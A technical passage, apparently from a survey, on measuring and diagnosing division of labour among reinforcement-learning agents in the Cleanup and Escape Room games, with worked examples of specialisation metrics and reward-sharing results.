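The one-cleaner group scores slightly lower than the split group on both versions of the divergence (0.72 bits for the whole group and 0.40 for the pairwise average), although each of its agents does only one job. The divergence depends on how evenly the agents are divided between the two roles as well as on how strictly each agent keeps to one role.

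The divergence also depends heavily on what counts as an action. Suppose a pure cleaner fires its beam on one step in five and moves on the rest, while a pure harvester only moves. Their divergence over these actions is 0.11, because both spend most of their time walking. Mieczkowski and colleagues avoided this problem by converting basic moves into seven high-level actions, such as putting an onion in a pot or serving soup. In Cleanup, the obvious equivalents are removing a tile and eating an apple. The values Mieczkowski and colleagues published come from the best-performing seed in each kitchen, so they describe the best runs rather than typical ones.

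#### Normalised mutual information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing which agent acted reduces the uncertainty about which task it performed:

I = H(task) − H(task, given the agent)

If all the agents are equally active, the mutual information equals the JSD of the whole group, so the split group again has 0.73 bits. Otherwise, mutual information gives busier agents more weight and idle agents none. The JSD gives an agent with two acts the same weight as one with 300, and it can't include an idle agent because that agent has no profile.

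Biologists divide mutual information by an entropy to compare insect colonies of different sizes, a method they credit to Gorelick and colleagues. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists* applied it to wasps that collected fluid, pulp or flesh, and *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance* applied it to bees. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour* applied it to a fish, with size classes in place of individuals.

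Dividing by H(task) gives a score that reaches 1 when each agent does only one task. Dividing by H(agent), the entropy of the agents' shares of all acts, gives a score that reaches 1 when only one agent does each task. The wasp study reports both scores and an overall index.

For the split group, the two scores are 0.76 and 0.32. The second score can't rise much above 0.4 in a five-agent game of Cleanup if the agents are about equally active, because knowing which of the two tasks was done gives at most 1 bit of information, and identifying one of five agents takes about 2.32 bits. If a paper reports a "division of labour index" without specifying which entropy it used, the index could be either score.

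Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, divide by whichever entropy is smaller:

NMI = I / min(H(agent), H(task))

This normalised mutual information ranges from 0 to 1 for any number of agents and tasks. In Cleanup, the tasks normally have the smaller entropy, so the split group scores 0.76, the sharing group 0 and the one-cleaner group 1. The group in which two agents do all the cleaning but every agent eats 160 apples scores 0.37. With two pure cleaners and three pure harvesters, the effective number of cleaners would still be 2, but the score would be 1.

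Mutual information is calculated from counts of how often each agent does each task, and these counts should be large. Even agents that choose tasks at random will differ by chance, which biases the score upward by about (N − 1)(T − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits, where N is the number of agents, T is the number of tasks and n is the total number of independent acts. With five agents, two tasks and 50 acts, the bias is 0.06 bits. The wasp study included only foragers with at least five recorded loads. In Cleanup, an agent at the river often removes several tiles in a row, so its acts are not independent and the bias is larger than the formula gives. An experimenter can estimate the bias by shuffling whole trips between agents and recomputing the score.

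The result also depends on the unit of effort. Cleaning one tile and harvesting one apple take different amounts of time, so counting time steps spent on each task would give a different score from counting tiles and apples. A paper should state which unit it uses. If the whole group only harvests, the score is undefined because I and H(task) are both 0.

#### Utilisation

Davtyan and colleagues studied networks that filled in missing parts of images from six visual domains, such as faces and aerial photographs. For each image, they called the network with the smallest error the expert, then measured the mutual information between experts and domains. They point out that this score can be close to 1 when one network handles almost every image.

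Suppose there are six equally common domains and six networks. One network is the expert on five domains, a second is the expert on the sixth, and the other four are never the expert on anything. The domain always determines the expert, so the normalised mutual information is 1. To catch such cases, Davtyan and colleagues also report utilisation, the entropy of the expert assignment divided by its maximum:

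U = H(expert) / log K

K is the number of networks, and both terms use the same logarithm base. U ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.25 in this example.

Applying this formula to all the acts in Cleanup would miss the problem, because the one-cleaner group scores 0.94 when the other four agents' eating is counted. The measure has to use only the cleaning shares, with H computed from s_1 to s_N and divided by log N. The one-cleaner group then scores 0, the split group 0.52 and the sharing group 1. The effective number of cleaners already shows nearly the same thing, so there is little reason to report both.

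#### Indices for single agents

Some measures score each agent separately. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) uses

SI = 1 − H(α) / log R,

where α is the agent's distribution of preference over R different conditions. To use it in Cleanup, replace α with the agent's effort profile and set R to 2. The index runs from 0 for an even profile to 1 for a single task, but it rises slowly. An agent that puts 90% of its effort into one of two tasks scores only 0.53.

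The bigger problem is that agents can all specialise in the same role. Five agents that only harvest would each score 1. The index is therefore useful for describing how strictly agents keep to their roles once other evidence has shown that there is more than one role.

*Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, a simulation of worker colonies, looks at the order of tasks instead:

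D = q / (p_1² + p_2²) − 1

Here q is the probability that a worker's next act is the same task as its last, averaged over workers. p_1 and p_2 are the two tasks' shares of all acts in the colony. D is 0 when workers choose at random, −1 when they always switch, and 1 when they never switch and the tasks are equally common. D excludes workers that stay idle throughout.

This index is misleading in Cleanup because the two tasks are on opposite sides of the map. Suppose each agent in the sharing group removes its 100 tiles in ten trips and eats for a while after each. It switches task only 19 times in 260 acts, so D is 0.76. Fully specialised agents with the same totals would score 0.90. The index mostly reflects that agents finish one task before walking across the map to the other, and calculating it requires the order of every agent's acts.

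### Distances between policies

The measures so far use what the agents did. Policy distances compare what the agents' networks would do if they all saw the same thing. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, collect a set of observations by running the agents, feed each observation to every policy, and measure how far apart the resulting action distributions are. The distance d(i, j) between two agents is based on these differences, and System Neural Diversity (SND) is the mean distance over all pairs:

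SND = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × sum of d(i, j) over all pairs

The score measures the distance between policies with the Wasserstein metric, which is based on how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions with means μ_1 and μ_2 and standard deviations σ_1 and σ_2, the distance is √((μ_1 − μ_2)² + (σ_1 − σ_2)²). The score is 0 when all the policies are identical and has no fixed upper limit. Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common alternative, goes to infinity as two policies with different means become nearly deterministic, which trained policies often do.

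This version suits robots that choose a speed or a force. Cleanup agents choose from a short list of actions, and there is no natural distance between turning left and firing a beam. Total variation distance works better here:

d = ½ × sum over actions of |π_i(a | o) − π_j(a | o)|

Here, π_i(a | o) is the probability that agent i takes action a when it observes o. The distance ranges from 0 to 1, and the experimenter averages it over the observations. Bettini and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by McKee and colleagues that used total variation this way, with sampled actions.

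An older alternative, hierarchic social entropy, clusters agents whose policies are closer than some threshold, computes the entropy of the cluster sizes, and adds up the result over all thresholds. Bettini and colleagues show that it differs from SND in how it changes as teams grow. If every pair of agents is at distance 1, SND is 1 for any number of agents, while hierarchic social entropy rises from 2.32 bits with five agents to 3.32 with ten. SND is therefore easier to compare between teams of different sizes. SND also falls as more agents adopt the same behaviour.

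Unlike the behaviour measures, policy distance can show when a difference in behaviour comes from the agents' circumstances rather than their policies. For example, if two agents share a network but start in different places, their effort profiles can differ even though their policy distance is 0.

Policy distance, however, has serious weaknesses as a measure of cleaning and harvesting. Two harvesters can have a large policy distance just because they prefer to turn in opposite directions. A harvester may also have rarely seen the river, so its response to a river observation is close to arbitrary, yet that response counts towards the score. The measure also requires access to the trained networks, which few papers release. Comparing the networks' parameters instead would not reliably measure roles either, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour.

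### Who gets the apples

Papers that don't log cleaning usually still report rewards. The most common measure of how evenly a group divides them is equality, which Hughes and colleagues defined in 2018 as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

E = 1 − (sum over all i and j of |R_i − R_j|) / (2N × sum of R_i)

R_i is agent i's return, the total reward it collects in an episode. If no return is negative, E ranges from 1/N, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all agents earn the same. If k agents earn zero and the rest earn equal amounts, E is 1 − k/N.

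That last case matters in Cleanup. The one-cleaner group scores 0.80 and the split group 0.64, so the group in which one agent does all the cleaning and earns no reward appears more equal. This happens because the four harvesters' identical returns raise the score more than the cleaner's zero return lowers it.

Equality is also unreliable in failing groups. Guo and colleagues warn that the Gini coefficient means less when agents eat few apples. Also, when a group's rewards and fines nearly cancel out, the total in the denominator is close to zero, and E can take almost any value below 1.

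The same formula works with tiles instead of rewards, and gives 0.42 for the split group, 1 for the sharing group and 0.20 for the one-cleaner group.

Mohamed and colleagues add two measures that respond more strongly to the worst-off agent. The lowest agent return is the smallest of the R_i, which is 10 in the split group, 160 in the sharing group and 0 in the one-cleaner group. Nash welfare is a kind of geometric mean. In the form they use for Cleanup, it is

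NW = exp(average of ln(1 + max(R_i, 0))) − 1.

When all agents earn the same, NW equals the average return, here 160 apples. Otherwise it is lower, at 88 for the split group and 69 for the one-cleaner group. NW ranks these two groups in the opposite order to equality because a return of zero sharply lowers a geometric mean. Without the added 1, a single zero would make the score 0. The formula treats negative returns as zeros, so an agent with heavy fines counts the same as one that earned nothing.

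None of these measures shows which agents clean. Suppose every agent in the split group cleaned 100 tiles, but two harvested slowly and still collected 10 and 30 apples. Equality, lowest return and Nash welfare would stay the same, while the effective number of cleaners would rise from 2.16 to 5. When a paper doesn't report tile counts, visit maps like those in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* help distinguish cleaners from idle agents.

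Collective return, the group's total reward, needs a separate check because papers scale it differently. Mohamed and colleagues add up the agents' returns, which gives 800 for each invented group. The 2018 paper describes an average over players, which would give 160. However, its formula divides the total by the number of time steps, which gives 0.8 for a 1,000-step episode.

### The measures side by side

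The ranges below assume five agents, two tasks and no negative returns. Policy distance is missing because the counts alone don't determine it.

| Measure | Data needed | Range | Split | Sharing | One cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of cleaners | tiles per agent | 1 to 5 | 2.16 | 5 | 1 |
| Cleaning share of the two lowest earners | tiles and rewards per agent | 0 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
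| Utilisation, cleaning only | tiles per agent | 0 to 1 | 0.52 | 1 | 0 |
| JSD, whole group, in bits | effort profile of each agent | 0 to 0.97 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.72 |
| JSD, average over pairs | effort profile of each agent | 0 to 0.6 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Normalised mutual information | counts of each task per agent | 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Equality of rewards | rewards per agent | 0.2 to 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.80 |
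| Lowest agent return | rewards per agent | 0 to the average return | 10 | 160 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | rewards per agent | 0 to the average return | 88 | 160 | 69 |

All nine measures separate the sharing group from the other two. They rank the split group and the one-cleaner group differently, because some reflect how few agents clean, some how strictly agents keep to one role, and some how badly the cleaners do.

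### Agent labels and averaging over runs

Every measure in the table gives the same result if two agents swap labels, so that each is credited with the other's work and reward. This is useful when agents take different roles in different runs, but only if the experimenter computes the measure within each run and then averages across runs.

Averaging each agent index's share across runs before computing the effective number can hide the split between cleaners and harvesters. In the earlier example of ten runs, each with a different pair of cleaners, the effective number is 2 in every run but 5 when computed from the averaged shares. Training curves that show the mean return of "agent 1" or "agent 2" over several seeds can hide the split in the same way.

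Averaging over the episodes of one run can have a similar effect. In one variant tested in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, all seven agents ate apples, and the agent that ate the most changed from episode to episode. The length of the averaging window therefore affects how specialised the agents appear, especially when they take turns.

Mohamed and colleagues plot individual agents over several seeds by ranking them within each seed by final return, then averaging the agents of the same rank. One curve, for example, averages the lowest earner from each of the eight seeds, whatever its agent index. Plotting cleaning shares by the same ranks shows how much of the cleaning is done by agents at each earnings rank.

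Ranking agents introduces a bias, because one always comes last even if they differ only by chance. Suppose five agents have no roles and collect 160 apples each on average, with a standard deviation of 20 due to chance. After ranking, the top agent averages about 183 and the bottom one about 137, which looks like a modest hierarchy. The lowest agent return is too low for the same reason. Longer evaluation reduces the bias, and Mohamed and colleagues average over the last 20,000 environment steps. The experimenter can also rank the agents on half of the evaluation episodes and plot their results from the other half, so that chance in the ranking episodes doesn't affect the plot.

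These methods discard the agent labels needed to study which agent takes which role. The raw counts should therefore include each agent's index, even if the published figures don't use it.

### A minimum set to report

A paper that claims a split in Cleanup should report the following for every seed, along with the number of episodes behind each figure:

- Total tiles removed and collective return, with the scaling of the return stated. Without them, a group that removes three tiles can look as specialised as one that removes 500.
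- Each agent's tile count and apple count, with its index. These ten numbers for a five-agent group are enough to recompute every measure in the table, and they show patterns that a single score hides.
- The effective number of cleaners. It has a plain meaning, needs no rewards and shows whether the work falls on one agent, two or all of them. Seeds with almost no cleaning should be listed separately, since their shares are mostly noise.
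- Normalised mutual information between agents and tasks, with the unit of effort stated. It shows whether the agents that clean also harvest, which the effective number can't.
- The lowest agent return. It shows what the split costs the worst-off agent, and it is easier to interpret than equality, which rates the one-cleaner group above the split group.

Policy distance is worth measuring only when a paper claims that the agents learned different policies, not just that they behaved differently.

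## How to tell division of labour from under-provision and turn-taking

Suppose all five agents clean early in training, but the effective number of cleaners later falls to two. This may be division of labour, where two agents now do all the cleaning the apples need. It may be under-provision, where three agents have stopped cleaning and the other two have not made up the difference, so the apples stop growing. Or it may be turn-taking, where a different pair cleans in each episode and every agent does a fair share in the long run.

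Three checks distinguish division of labour from under-provision and turn-taking. The experimenter first compares how concentrated cleaning is among agents with the total amount of cleaning, then varies the time window, and finally changes the agents' circumstances. This order saves work because the first two checks usually need only logs, while the third needs new runs with the trained agents.

### Total cleaning and collective return

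The effective number of cleaners should share a plot with total cleaning and collective return. These invented figures describe two groups that start alike:

| | Both groups, early | Group A, late | Group B, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of cleaners | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Tiles removed per episode | 520 | 530 | 200 |
| Apples eaten per episode | 800 | 850 | 150 |

Group A has a division of labour and group B has under-provision. The choice of baseline matters. Guo and colleagues, who noticed this ambiguity in teams of language models, used the second trial as the baseline for comparison with the fifth, because agents were still working out how to clean in the first.

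The cleaning quota of the 2018 game, about one tile every two steps, also limits how long apples can have grown. Because the river starts saturated, a group that removes R tiles can have kept it below saturation for at most about 2R steps. For group B, that is 400 of the 1,000 steps, and no apples grew during the rest. (The limit is looser in versions that start with a cleaner river.)

However, a total above 500 tiles doesn't prove that the river was clean. In a river of 100 tiles that starts with 40 under waste, a group that holds waste at 35% removes about 505 tiles in an episode, and a group that holds it at 10% removes about 530. By the growth rule given earlier, apples grow six times as fast in the second case. Collective return reflects this difference, and a log of the waste level would show it directly. Return can't replace the tile counts, though, because it also falls when agents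 fine one another or harvest badly.

How few agents can do all the cleaning before it becomes insufficient depends on the version of the game. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) write in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that having two agents clean at once is usually most efficient in their seven-player game, and that one agent can't keep apples growing quickly. Going from three effective cleaners to two could therefore help in that game, but going from two to one would probably hurt.

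### The time window

Now suppose that two of five agents clean in every episode and share the work equally, but the pair changes. Agents 1 and 2 clean first, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5, then 5 and 1. The effective number of cleaners depends on how many episodes the experimenter pools before computing it:

| Episodes pooled | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair every time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
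| Rotating pair | 2 | 2.67 | 3.60 | 4.57 | 5 |
| All five share every episode | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The rotating pair looks like the fixed pair in any single episode, and like a group with no roles in the five-episode total.

Agents can also swap roles within an episode. Leibo and colleagues built test agents for their seven-player game that alternate between cleaning and eating every 250 steps. A whole-episode total would make them look like part-time cleaners, so the shortest measurement window has to be shorter than a turn. It should also be several times longer than a trip between the river and the orchard, or every agent will look specialised.

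A role change caused by learning can be mistaken for turn-taking. If agent 1 cleans for the first half of training and agent 2 for the second half, their cleaning totals are equal, but a single switch during training is not useful evidence of turn-taking. The experimenter should stop the agents' learning before collecting the episodes for this check.

#### Equal totals without turns

If chance picks the two cleaners in each episode, all five agents will also have cleaned about equally often after many episodes. The order in which agents clean distinguishes a regular rotation from chance. In the example above, every agent cleans exactly twice in any five consecutive episodes, which would happen in only about 2% of five-episode windows if the pairs were chosen at random.

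*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) measured turn-taking in the Honey-Jar Game, where agents compete for one prize. On each step, each agent moves towards the prize or waits. An agent that arrives alone gets 100 points. If two or more agents, but not all, arrive together, each gets a smaller fixed reward. If all the agents arrive together, none gets anything. Under perfect alternation, each of the n agents wins alone exactly once in every n consecutive episodes.

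The strictest of their main measures slides a window of n episodes along the record. In each window, it divides the number of agents with exactly one solo win by the total number of arrivals, then averages the results. Suppose agents A, B and C play six episodes. A, B and C win the first three in turn, A and B share the fourth, C wins the fifth, and A wins the sixth. With n = 3, the four windows score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, for an average of 0.5. The third window scores 0 because C is the only solo winner and wins twice.

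Five independent learners scored 0.04 on this measure, compared with 0.20 for agents that acted at random. Yet the ratio of their lowest total payoff to their highest was 0.96, which looks almost perfectly fair. The ratio can be high without turn-taking because tied agents receive equal rewards. It also leaves out any agent that earned nothing, so shutting an agent out completely doesn't lower it. Even random agents scored about 0.93 on a similar ratio based on solo wins.

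These agents learned with a simple table-based method, but a deep version tested with three agents did no better. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, proposes approximations of these measures that require less computation, for use with larger groups.

In Cleanup, the experimenter would track turns at the river rather than prizes. For a group with two cleaners at a time, they could report the share of five-episode windows in which every agent cleans exactly twice, alongside the 2% expected by chance.

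### Escape Room: the same payers or different ones

Escape Room is a smaller game in which some agents must lose points for others to gain them. On each step, every agent chooses to stay where it is, pull a lever or go to a door. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever. If enough agents pull it on the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door receives 10 points.

In the five-agent version that Mohamed and colleagues used, three agents have to pull the lever, and an episode lasts at most five steps. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 × 1 = 17 points. Agents trained to maximise only their own reward don't learn to pull the lever, because pulling benefits only others.

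With a suitable social preference, agents learn to open the door, but their roles become fixed. On every seed of the five-agent runs that Mohamed and colleagues plot in detail, two agents left in every episode and three never did. The curves rank agents within each seed, so they don't show whether the same agent indices left on every seed.

Collective return doesn't show whether roles are fixed, because the group earns 17 points whichever three agents pull. Mohamed and colleagues therefore record each agent's exit rate, the fraction of episodes in which it gets out. Fixed roles give exit rates of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Mohamed and colleagues count roles as shared on a seed if this standard deviation is below 0.20 and every agent earns a positive average return.

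A rota would meet both conditions. Over five episodes, each agent would pull three times and leave twice, averaging 3.4 points per episode, and the group would still earn 17 points in every episode.

#### A record of past returns

To spread the burden, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a "standing ledger", a running record of what every agent has earned in past episodes. The agents can't see one another's rewards, so each learns a model of its own reward and uses it to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do. The record is a plain average for the first 100 episodes and then gives more weight to recent ones. Training discounts further gains for an agent that has been ahead of the others.

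The size of an agent's lead is

ahead = a / (a + c).

Here a is the agent's average lead over the others, with its lead over any agent that has earned more counted as zero. The scale c is the absolute value of the agent's own average return plus the mean absolute value of the others' returns. Under fixed roles, an agent that always leaves has earned 10 per episode, the same as one other agent and 11 more than each of the other three. So a = 33/4 = 8.25, c = 10 + 13/4 = 13.25, and the lead is 0.38. If all agents have earned the same, the lead is 0 and there is no discount.

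Mohamed and colleagues apply the discount only after a warm-up and once some agent averages more than 2 points per episode. When they applied it from the start, it penalised the first agent that earned anything, and cooperation never formed.

None of the groups shared roles on any seed without the ledger. With it, most did on every seed:

| Agents (pulls needed) | Social preference | Share of the best return | Lowest agent return | Seeds with shared roles |
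|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | benevolence | 71% | 1.51 | 8 of 8 |
| 5 (3) | benevolence | 80% | 0.11 | 6 of 8 |
| 5 (3) | inequity aversion | 77% | 1.27 | 8 of 8 |
| 7 (4) | inequity aversion | 72% | 1.20 | 8 of 8 |
| 5 (3) | inequity aversion, true rewards | 74% | 0.94 | 8 of 8 |
| 7 (4) | inequity aversion, true rewards | 69% | 0.48 | 6 of 8 |

Benevolence here means that an agent values the other agents' average outcome. In the last two rows, agents could see one another's actual rewards, and the runs without the ledger also used different training settings, so those comparisons are less well controlled.

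Some of these results fit the label "shared" only loosely. In the second row, the worst-off agent earned 0.11 points per episode, far below the 3.4 it would earn under a rota. The spread of exit rates was about 0.13 on all eight seeds, so the two that failed probably did so because the worst-off agent's return was not positive.

A larger sample of 20 seeds for the same group gave much more even exit rates, between 35% and 41%. These are probably averages for each agent index over all the seeds, since rates that close together can't have a standard deviation of 0.13. Such averages would hide differences between agents that remain within each run.

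#### Why sharing loses about a quarter of the return

Mohamed and colleagues describe their exit rates as frequencies, not an order of turns. Every agent sometimes pulls, but the agents don't agree on who should pull this time. In the five-agent groups, each pulled on the first step with an average probability of 0.35. If they chose independently, the chance that exactly three pulled would be

10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² ≈ 0.18.

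The observed share was also 0.18. Independent choices would produce too few pulls about 76% of the time, in which case the door stays shut and the agents that pulled lose their points. They would produce too many about 5% of the time, in which case the door opens but an agent that could have left loses points by pulling. The three-agent groups show the same pattern, with a predicted share of 0.44 and an observed share of 0.46.

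The first step explains where the return is lost but not how much of it is lost. If every step had the same odds as the first, the group would average about 7.4 points per episode, even if every agent that didn't pull went to the door. The group earned about 13.5. The agents must therefore coordinate better on later steps, probably because each can see whether the others are at the start, the lever or the door.

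The five-agent return stayed at about 13.5 points when Mohamed and colleagues gave the benevolent agents better information about the past. In one test, the agents could see their own standing when choosing an action. In another, a single accurate, shared ledger replaced their separate estimated ones. Each test used three seeds. The agents lack a convention for using the record to decide who pulls next.

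#### Why the ledger did not help in Cleanup

Mohamed and colleagues also tried the ledger in Cleanup with five benevolent agents, two of which did most of the cleaning. Without the ledger, the group collected 1,551 apples per episode on the three tuning seeds, and its poorest agent collected 78. The best of 24 ledger settings raised the poorest agent's return to 86, an increase within the variation between seeds. The four strongest settings cut the group's total to between 481 and 830 apples without helping the poorest agent. No setting did well enough to justify a test on new seeds.

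Their explanation is that cleaning is continuous work, not a role that agents can take in turns. In Escape Room, an agent switches role with a single action, and the payoff follows within a few steps. A harvester in Cleanup has to walk to the river and clean for some time, and the resulting apples may go to others. Discounting its apples gives it less reason to eat, but no direct reason to clean. This is probably why the strongest settings reduced the total so much. In the same study, inequity-averse agents that could see true rewards stopped eating when the penalty for being ahead was strong.

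But agents can take turns in Cleanup. The role-rotating program in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* used a fixed schedule that set when each agent switched roles, whereas the ledger does not set when agents switch.

### Whether the role belongs to the agent or the situation

A group can appear to take turns simply because agents start each episode in new places. If whichever agent starts nearest the river does the cleaning, the group will have clear roles within each episode and equal totals over many, even if all the agents have learned the same policy. To find out whether a role belongs to the agent, the experimenter stops all learning and changes something around it:

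| Change | If the role belongs to the agent | If the role depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| New partners that already clean enough | a cleaner keeps cleaning | it moves to the orchard |
| A cleaner is missing | harvesters keep harvesting | one of them starts to clean |
| A cleaner and a harvester swap starting places | each keeps its role | they swap roles |
| Copies of one agent fill the group | all clean or all harvest | the copies split into roles |

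#### Changing the partners

Melting Pot has ready-made tests of this kind for the seven-player game. In "visitor" tests, a few of the trained agents join a larger group of unfamiliar ones. In one, three visitors join four agents that clean almost all the time, and the visitors do best by eating. In "resident" tests, the trained agents are the majority. In one, four of them play with three newcomers that never clean. Leibo and colleagues expect groups to do badly in this test if they rely on particular agents for all the cleaning.

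This test is severe for fixed roles because Melting Pot draws each trained agent independently, so a group can include one agent twice and omit another. If two of seven trained agents clean and the other five only harvest, the chance that four independent draws include no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%. Leibo and colleagues designed the benchmark to penalise fixed specialisation, and they prefer agents that choose their roles in response to what others are doing.

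A "universalisation" test fills all seven places with copies of one trained agent. Copies of a pure harvester get no apples because nobody cleans, and copies of a pure cleaner leave the apples uneaten. If the copies divide into cleaners and harvesters, the difference must come from their circumstances, since their networks are identical.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) defines Melting Pot's main score as the average return of the agents under test, so the score alone does not identify roles. A low average could come from idle harvesters or exploited cleaners. To identify roles, the experimenter also needs to know how many tiles each agent cleaned and how many apples it ate. These counts also help distinguish adaptation from confusion. A cleaner that moves to the orchard and eats more has probably adapted to its new partners, while one that stops cleaning and eats nothing may be reacting badly to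 behaviour it never encountered in training.

Some earlier evidence amounts to a partner test. For example, McKee and colleagues found lasting roles in groups whose members changed. Guo and colleagues compared language models in groups of copies and in mixed groups, and rotated the models among seats.

*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) is a useful model of a well-controlled design, although its agents learn only where to move and are permanently either producers or free-riders. After training, Zhang and Zhao froze the producers' policies and replaced their free-riding partners with ones that moved at random. The producers' clustering score rose from 7.9 to 11.0. All conditions used the same starting placements, so differences in placement could not explain the change. Zhang and Zhao also averaged the test runs from each training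 seed before comparing conditions, which avoids treating repeated tests of one trained group as independent evidence.

#### Removing a cleaner

In a removal test, researchers take one cleaner out of a trained group and record whether another agent starts to clean, how soon, and how much. The test needs a control in which a harvester is removed instead, because removing any agent also reduces competition for the apples. In the 2018 game, the amount of waste to remove does not shrink with the group, so the remaining agents have to make up all of the lost cleaning.

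The result can be misleading if some agents clean only when others do. One of the Melting Pot tests includes an agent that cleans only while at least two others are cleaning. If one of those two leaves, this agent also stops, and the number of cleaners drops from three to one. An experimenter who saw only the drop might conclude that two cleaners had abandoned fixed roles, even though one was following the same rule as before.

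Replacing the cleaner with an agent that never cleans, as in the resident test above, preserves the group size and the number of agents competing for apples, so the results can differ from those obtained by removing the cleaner.

#### Moving the starting position

If the game draws new starting positions for every episode, as the 2025 version of Cleanup does, the experimenter can use existing logs to test whether an agent's role depends on where it starts. The experimenter can sort the episodes by which agent started nearest the river and compare the cleaning shares. If agent 1 does 90% of the cleaning when it starts nearest and 85% when agent 2 starts nearest, its role barely depends on its starting position. If its share falls from 90% to 10%, its role depends mostly on its starting position.

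In games with fixed starting places, the experimenter has to swap them and run new episodes. An agent that always started by the river during training may have learned to clean only from there, so its first few hundred steps after the swap are worth analysing separately. It may wander for a while in an unfamiliar part of the map and then go back to cleaning.

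## Which learning rules produce the split

A trainer chooses each agent's reward, whether the agents share a network, and how much of the map they see. In Cleanup, the choice of reward has mattered most so far. Selfish agents usually clean too little, while agents that value other agents' rewards often split so sharply into cleaners and harvesters that some never eat an apple.

### Selfish, guilty and altruistic agents

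In 2018, Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five with A3C, an actor-critic method that runs many copies of the game in parallel. Selfish agents failed to keep the apples growing. When all five agents were averse to being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's return was high. They show the two cleaners in a video but don't report how many tiles each agent cleaned.

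Aversion to being behind did not help, because it gives agents a reason to fine those who are ahead, and fines don't make cleaning itself more attractive. Aversion to being ahead does make cleaning more attractive, because an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. This works only if most of the group has this aversion, since selfish agents exploit those that have it.

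McKee and colleagues used social value orientation instead, which is a preferred balance between an agent's own reward and everyone else's. They express the balance as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

Each agent maximises r − w × |θ* − θ|, where r is its own reward, θ* is its preferred angle and w is the strength of that preference. The penalty is zero when everyone earns the same if θ* is 45°, and when the others earn everything if θ* is 90°.

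Populations in which every agent preferred 45° had an average collective return of 1.1, hardly better than selfish populations. They may have failed because the angle does not depend on how much the group earns, so agents that all earn almost nothing are already close to the target. Populations at 90° reached 564, with the reward concentrated in a small proportion of the agents.

Mixed populations with an average angle of 75° did much better, earning 1,939. McKee and colleagues credit diversity, but they had no uniform population at 75°, so their comparison changed the average preference as well as the diversity. The only average they tested with both kinds of population was 45°, where neither kind solved the game (mixed populations earned 6.3 and uniform ones 1.1).

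### Teams that share their reward

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, divided six agents into three teams of two. Each agent learned from

R = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × group average,

where the three weights add up to 1 and make up the agent's "credo". They trained all 21 combinations in steps of 0.2, with eight seeds each. The learning algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an actor-critic method that limits how far one update can move the policy.

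The weights determine what an apple is worth to an agent, depending on who eats it. The table gives those values for the four settings that Radke and colleagues examined in detail:

| Weights (ψ, φ, ω) | Own apple | Teammate's apple | Another team's apple | Roles in a typical run | Mean reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 4 cleaners, 2 harvesters | 230 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2 cleaners, 4 harvesters | 306 |
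| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | fewer than 2 full-time cleaners | 250 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 2 cleaners, 4 harvesters | 299 |

When the agents shared all their reward, too many of them cleaned. Two of the four cleaners could have raised everyone's reward by harvesting instead, but each would have received only a sixth of a point per apple it ate. Making agents slightly self-interested doubled that value, and the typical group then had four harvesters. In the last row, two teams each had a cleaner and a harvester, and the third had two harvesters that relied on the other teams' cleaning.

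The groups in the first two rows both split into roles but differ in how many agents clean. The 33% gain between them therefore shows the value of having the right number of cleaners, but is not evidence that fixed roles are better than sharing the work.

Radke and colleagues describe the roles in one typical run per setting. Four harvesters eating about 600 apples each, as in their description, would give a mean of 400 per agent, including the cleaners. The reported means are about 300, so some of the other seeds probably did worse. The study's equality scores are based on rewards after sharing, so a group can score close to 1 even if its cleaners eat nothing.

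#### Team size

In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) put all the agents in one team that divides its reward equally, and ran each team size ten times. Teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half harvesting. In a team of three, two cleaned and one harvested. Reward fell in teams larger than four. With six agents, three cleaned, but two of them cleaned the same stretch of river, which added few apples.

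Their explanation is that pooling rewards makes cleaning easier to learn at first and harder later. They use a toy world where agents switch on a reward in one place and can collect it only in another. A lone agent gets nothing for using the switch. In a team of n that shares a reward of r, an agent using the switch gets at least r/n whenever a teammate collects at the same moment, so it can learn that the switch is worth using.

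But as the team grows, each agent's actions have less effect on the average reward. In a team of n agents whose rewards vary independently, the effect of one agent's apple on the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the noise from its teammates' rewards shrinks only in proportion to about 1/√n. It is therefore harder for each agent to learn whether its own actions made a difference. This could also explain why the fully shared group of six had four cleaners.

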